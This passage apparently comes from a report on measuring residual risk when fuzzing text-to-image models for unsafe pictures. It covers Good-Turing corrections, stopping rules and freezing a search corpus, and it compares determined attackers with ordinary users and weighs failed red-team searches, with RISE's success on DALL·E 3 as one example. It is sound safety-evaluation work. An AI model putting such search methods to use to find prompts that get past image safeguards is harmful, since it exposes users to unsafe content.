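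Lee and Böhme compared two corrections on eight programs. The first counts singletons only among the inputs since the fuzzer last added something to its corpus, and its estimate was too low by a factor of at least 100 on every program. The second makes a separate estimate for each input in the corpus, using only the mutations of that input, and weights it by how often the fuzzer picks that input. Its estimate was typically about 70 times too high, or 33 times with their method of counting singletons. An estimate that is too high won't make a tester stop too early. The second correction would probably do worse with images, because it assigns a high default value to any input the fuzzer has hardly mutated, and a search that spreads 5,000 pictures over a corpus of 500 prompts makes only ten for each prompt.

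Researchers have also studied when testers should stop. In *Extrapolating Coverage Rate in Greybox Fuzzing*, Liyanage, Lee and colleagues try to predict how quickly a fuzzer will find new code later on, so that a tester could plan to stop when the rate falls below, say, ten new branches in 15 minutes. Another proposal is to wait until as many species have been seen twice as once, on the theory that feedback has little effect after that. The supporting proof covers only the case in which all species are equally common. *Evaluating Impact of Coverage Feedback on Estimators for Maximum Reachability in Fuzzing* (Attanayake, Liyanage and colleagues, 2026) sets out a plan to test the idea by comparing fuzzers with and without feedback, and by using artificial programs with a known amount of reachable code.

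A search for unsafe prompts can make the estimate too low or too high. If it keeps rewriting one successful prompt, most of its pictures fall in a few cells, and the estimate is low only because the search is narrow. If it uses a language model to write one prompt for each of 100 cells, every cell gets one picture and the estimate is 100%, although no empty cells remain. Böhme excludes whitebox fuzzers from his model for the same reason, since they are designed to take a new path with every test.

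With a small budget, the simplest remedy is to stop adapting the search before measuring. A tester could generate 2,000 pictures during the search, freeze the corpus, and then generate 3,000 more from prompts and mutations chosen at random with fixed probabilities. If each of those 3,000 pictures comes from a fresh draw, the Good-Turing estimate is valid for them, and if all of them are safe, the upper bound on the chance of an unsafe picture is 0.1%. These results apply only to the frozen fuzzer, because more searching might have added a prompt that made unsafe pictures much more likely.

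### Ordinary users and determined ones

A random sample of real prompts is good for estimating how often ordinary users will get an unsafe picture, but it can easily miss prompts that a determined person could find. Suppose one real prompt in a million reliably produces an unsafe picture. A sample of 5,000 will contain no such prompt 99.5% of the time, and few users will ever type one. But somebody who finds one can use it repeatedly and post it for others to copy.

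Even a person with no skill may get an unsafe picture by trying many times. If 5,000 attempts produce no unsafe pictures, the unsafe rate could still be as high as 0.06%. At that rate, someone who makes another 5,000 random attempts has a 95% chance of getting at least one unsafe picture.

Skilled people do better than random attempts, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that risks may still be high when a team of testers finds none, because results vary with the team, its instructions and the number of rounds of attack. On DALL·E 3, for example, RISE succeeded where three older methods had no confirmed successes, so a tester with only the older methods might have concluded that the model was safe.

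Kaur's analysis suggests judging a failed search by how much more often the search succeeds against unsafe models than against safe ones. In an invented example, a search succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones, so one failed search cuts the odds that a model is unsafe by a factor of nine. Getting the same evidence from a fixed list would take about 4,400 prompts if the unsafe model failed on one prompt in 1,000 and the safe model on one in 2,000. If the search succeeded against 90% of both kinds of model, a failed search would provide no evidence about whether a model is unsafe.

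A tester could estimate these rates by running the fuzzer on models with known faults, such as older versions with some safeguards switched off. Finding nothing in a new model means little unless the fuzzer usually finds these known faults. Even then, the result is evidence mainly about people who search in similar ways. Böhme limits the estimate of residual risk to attackers with no more resources than the tester.
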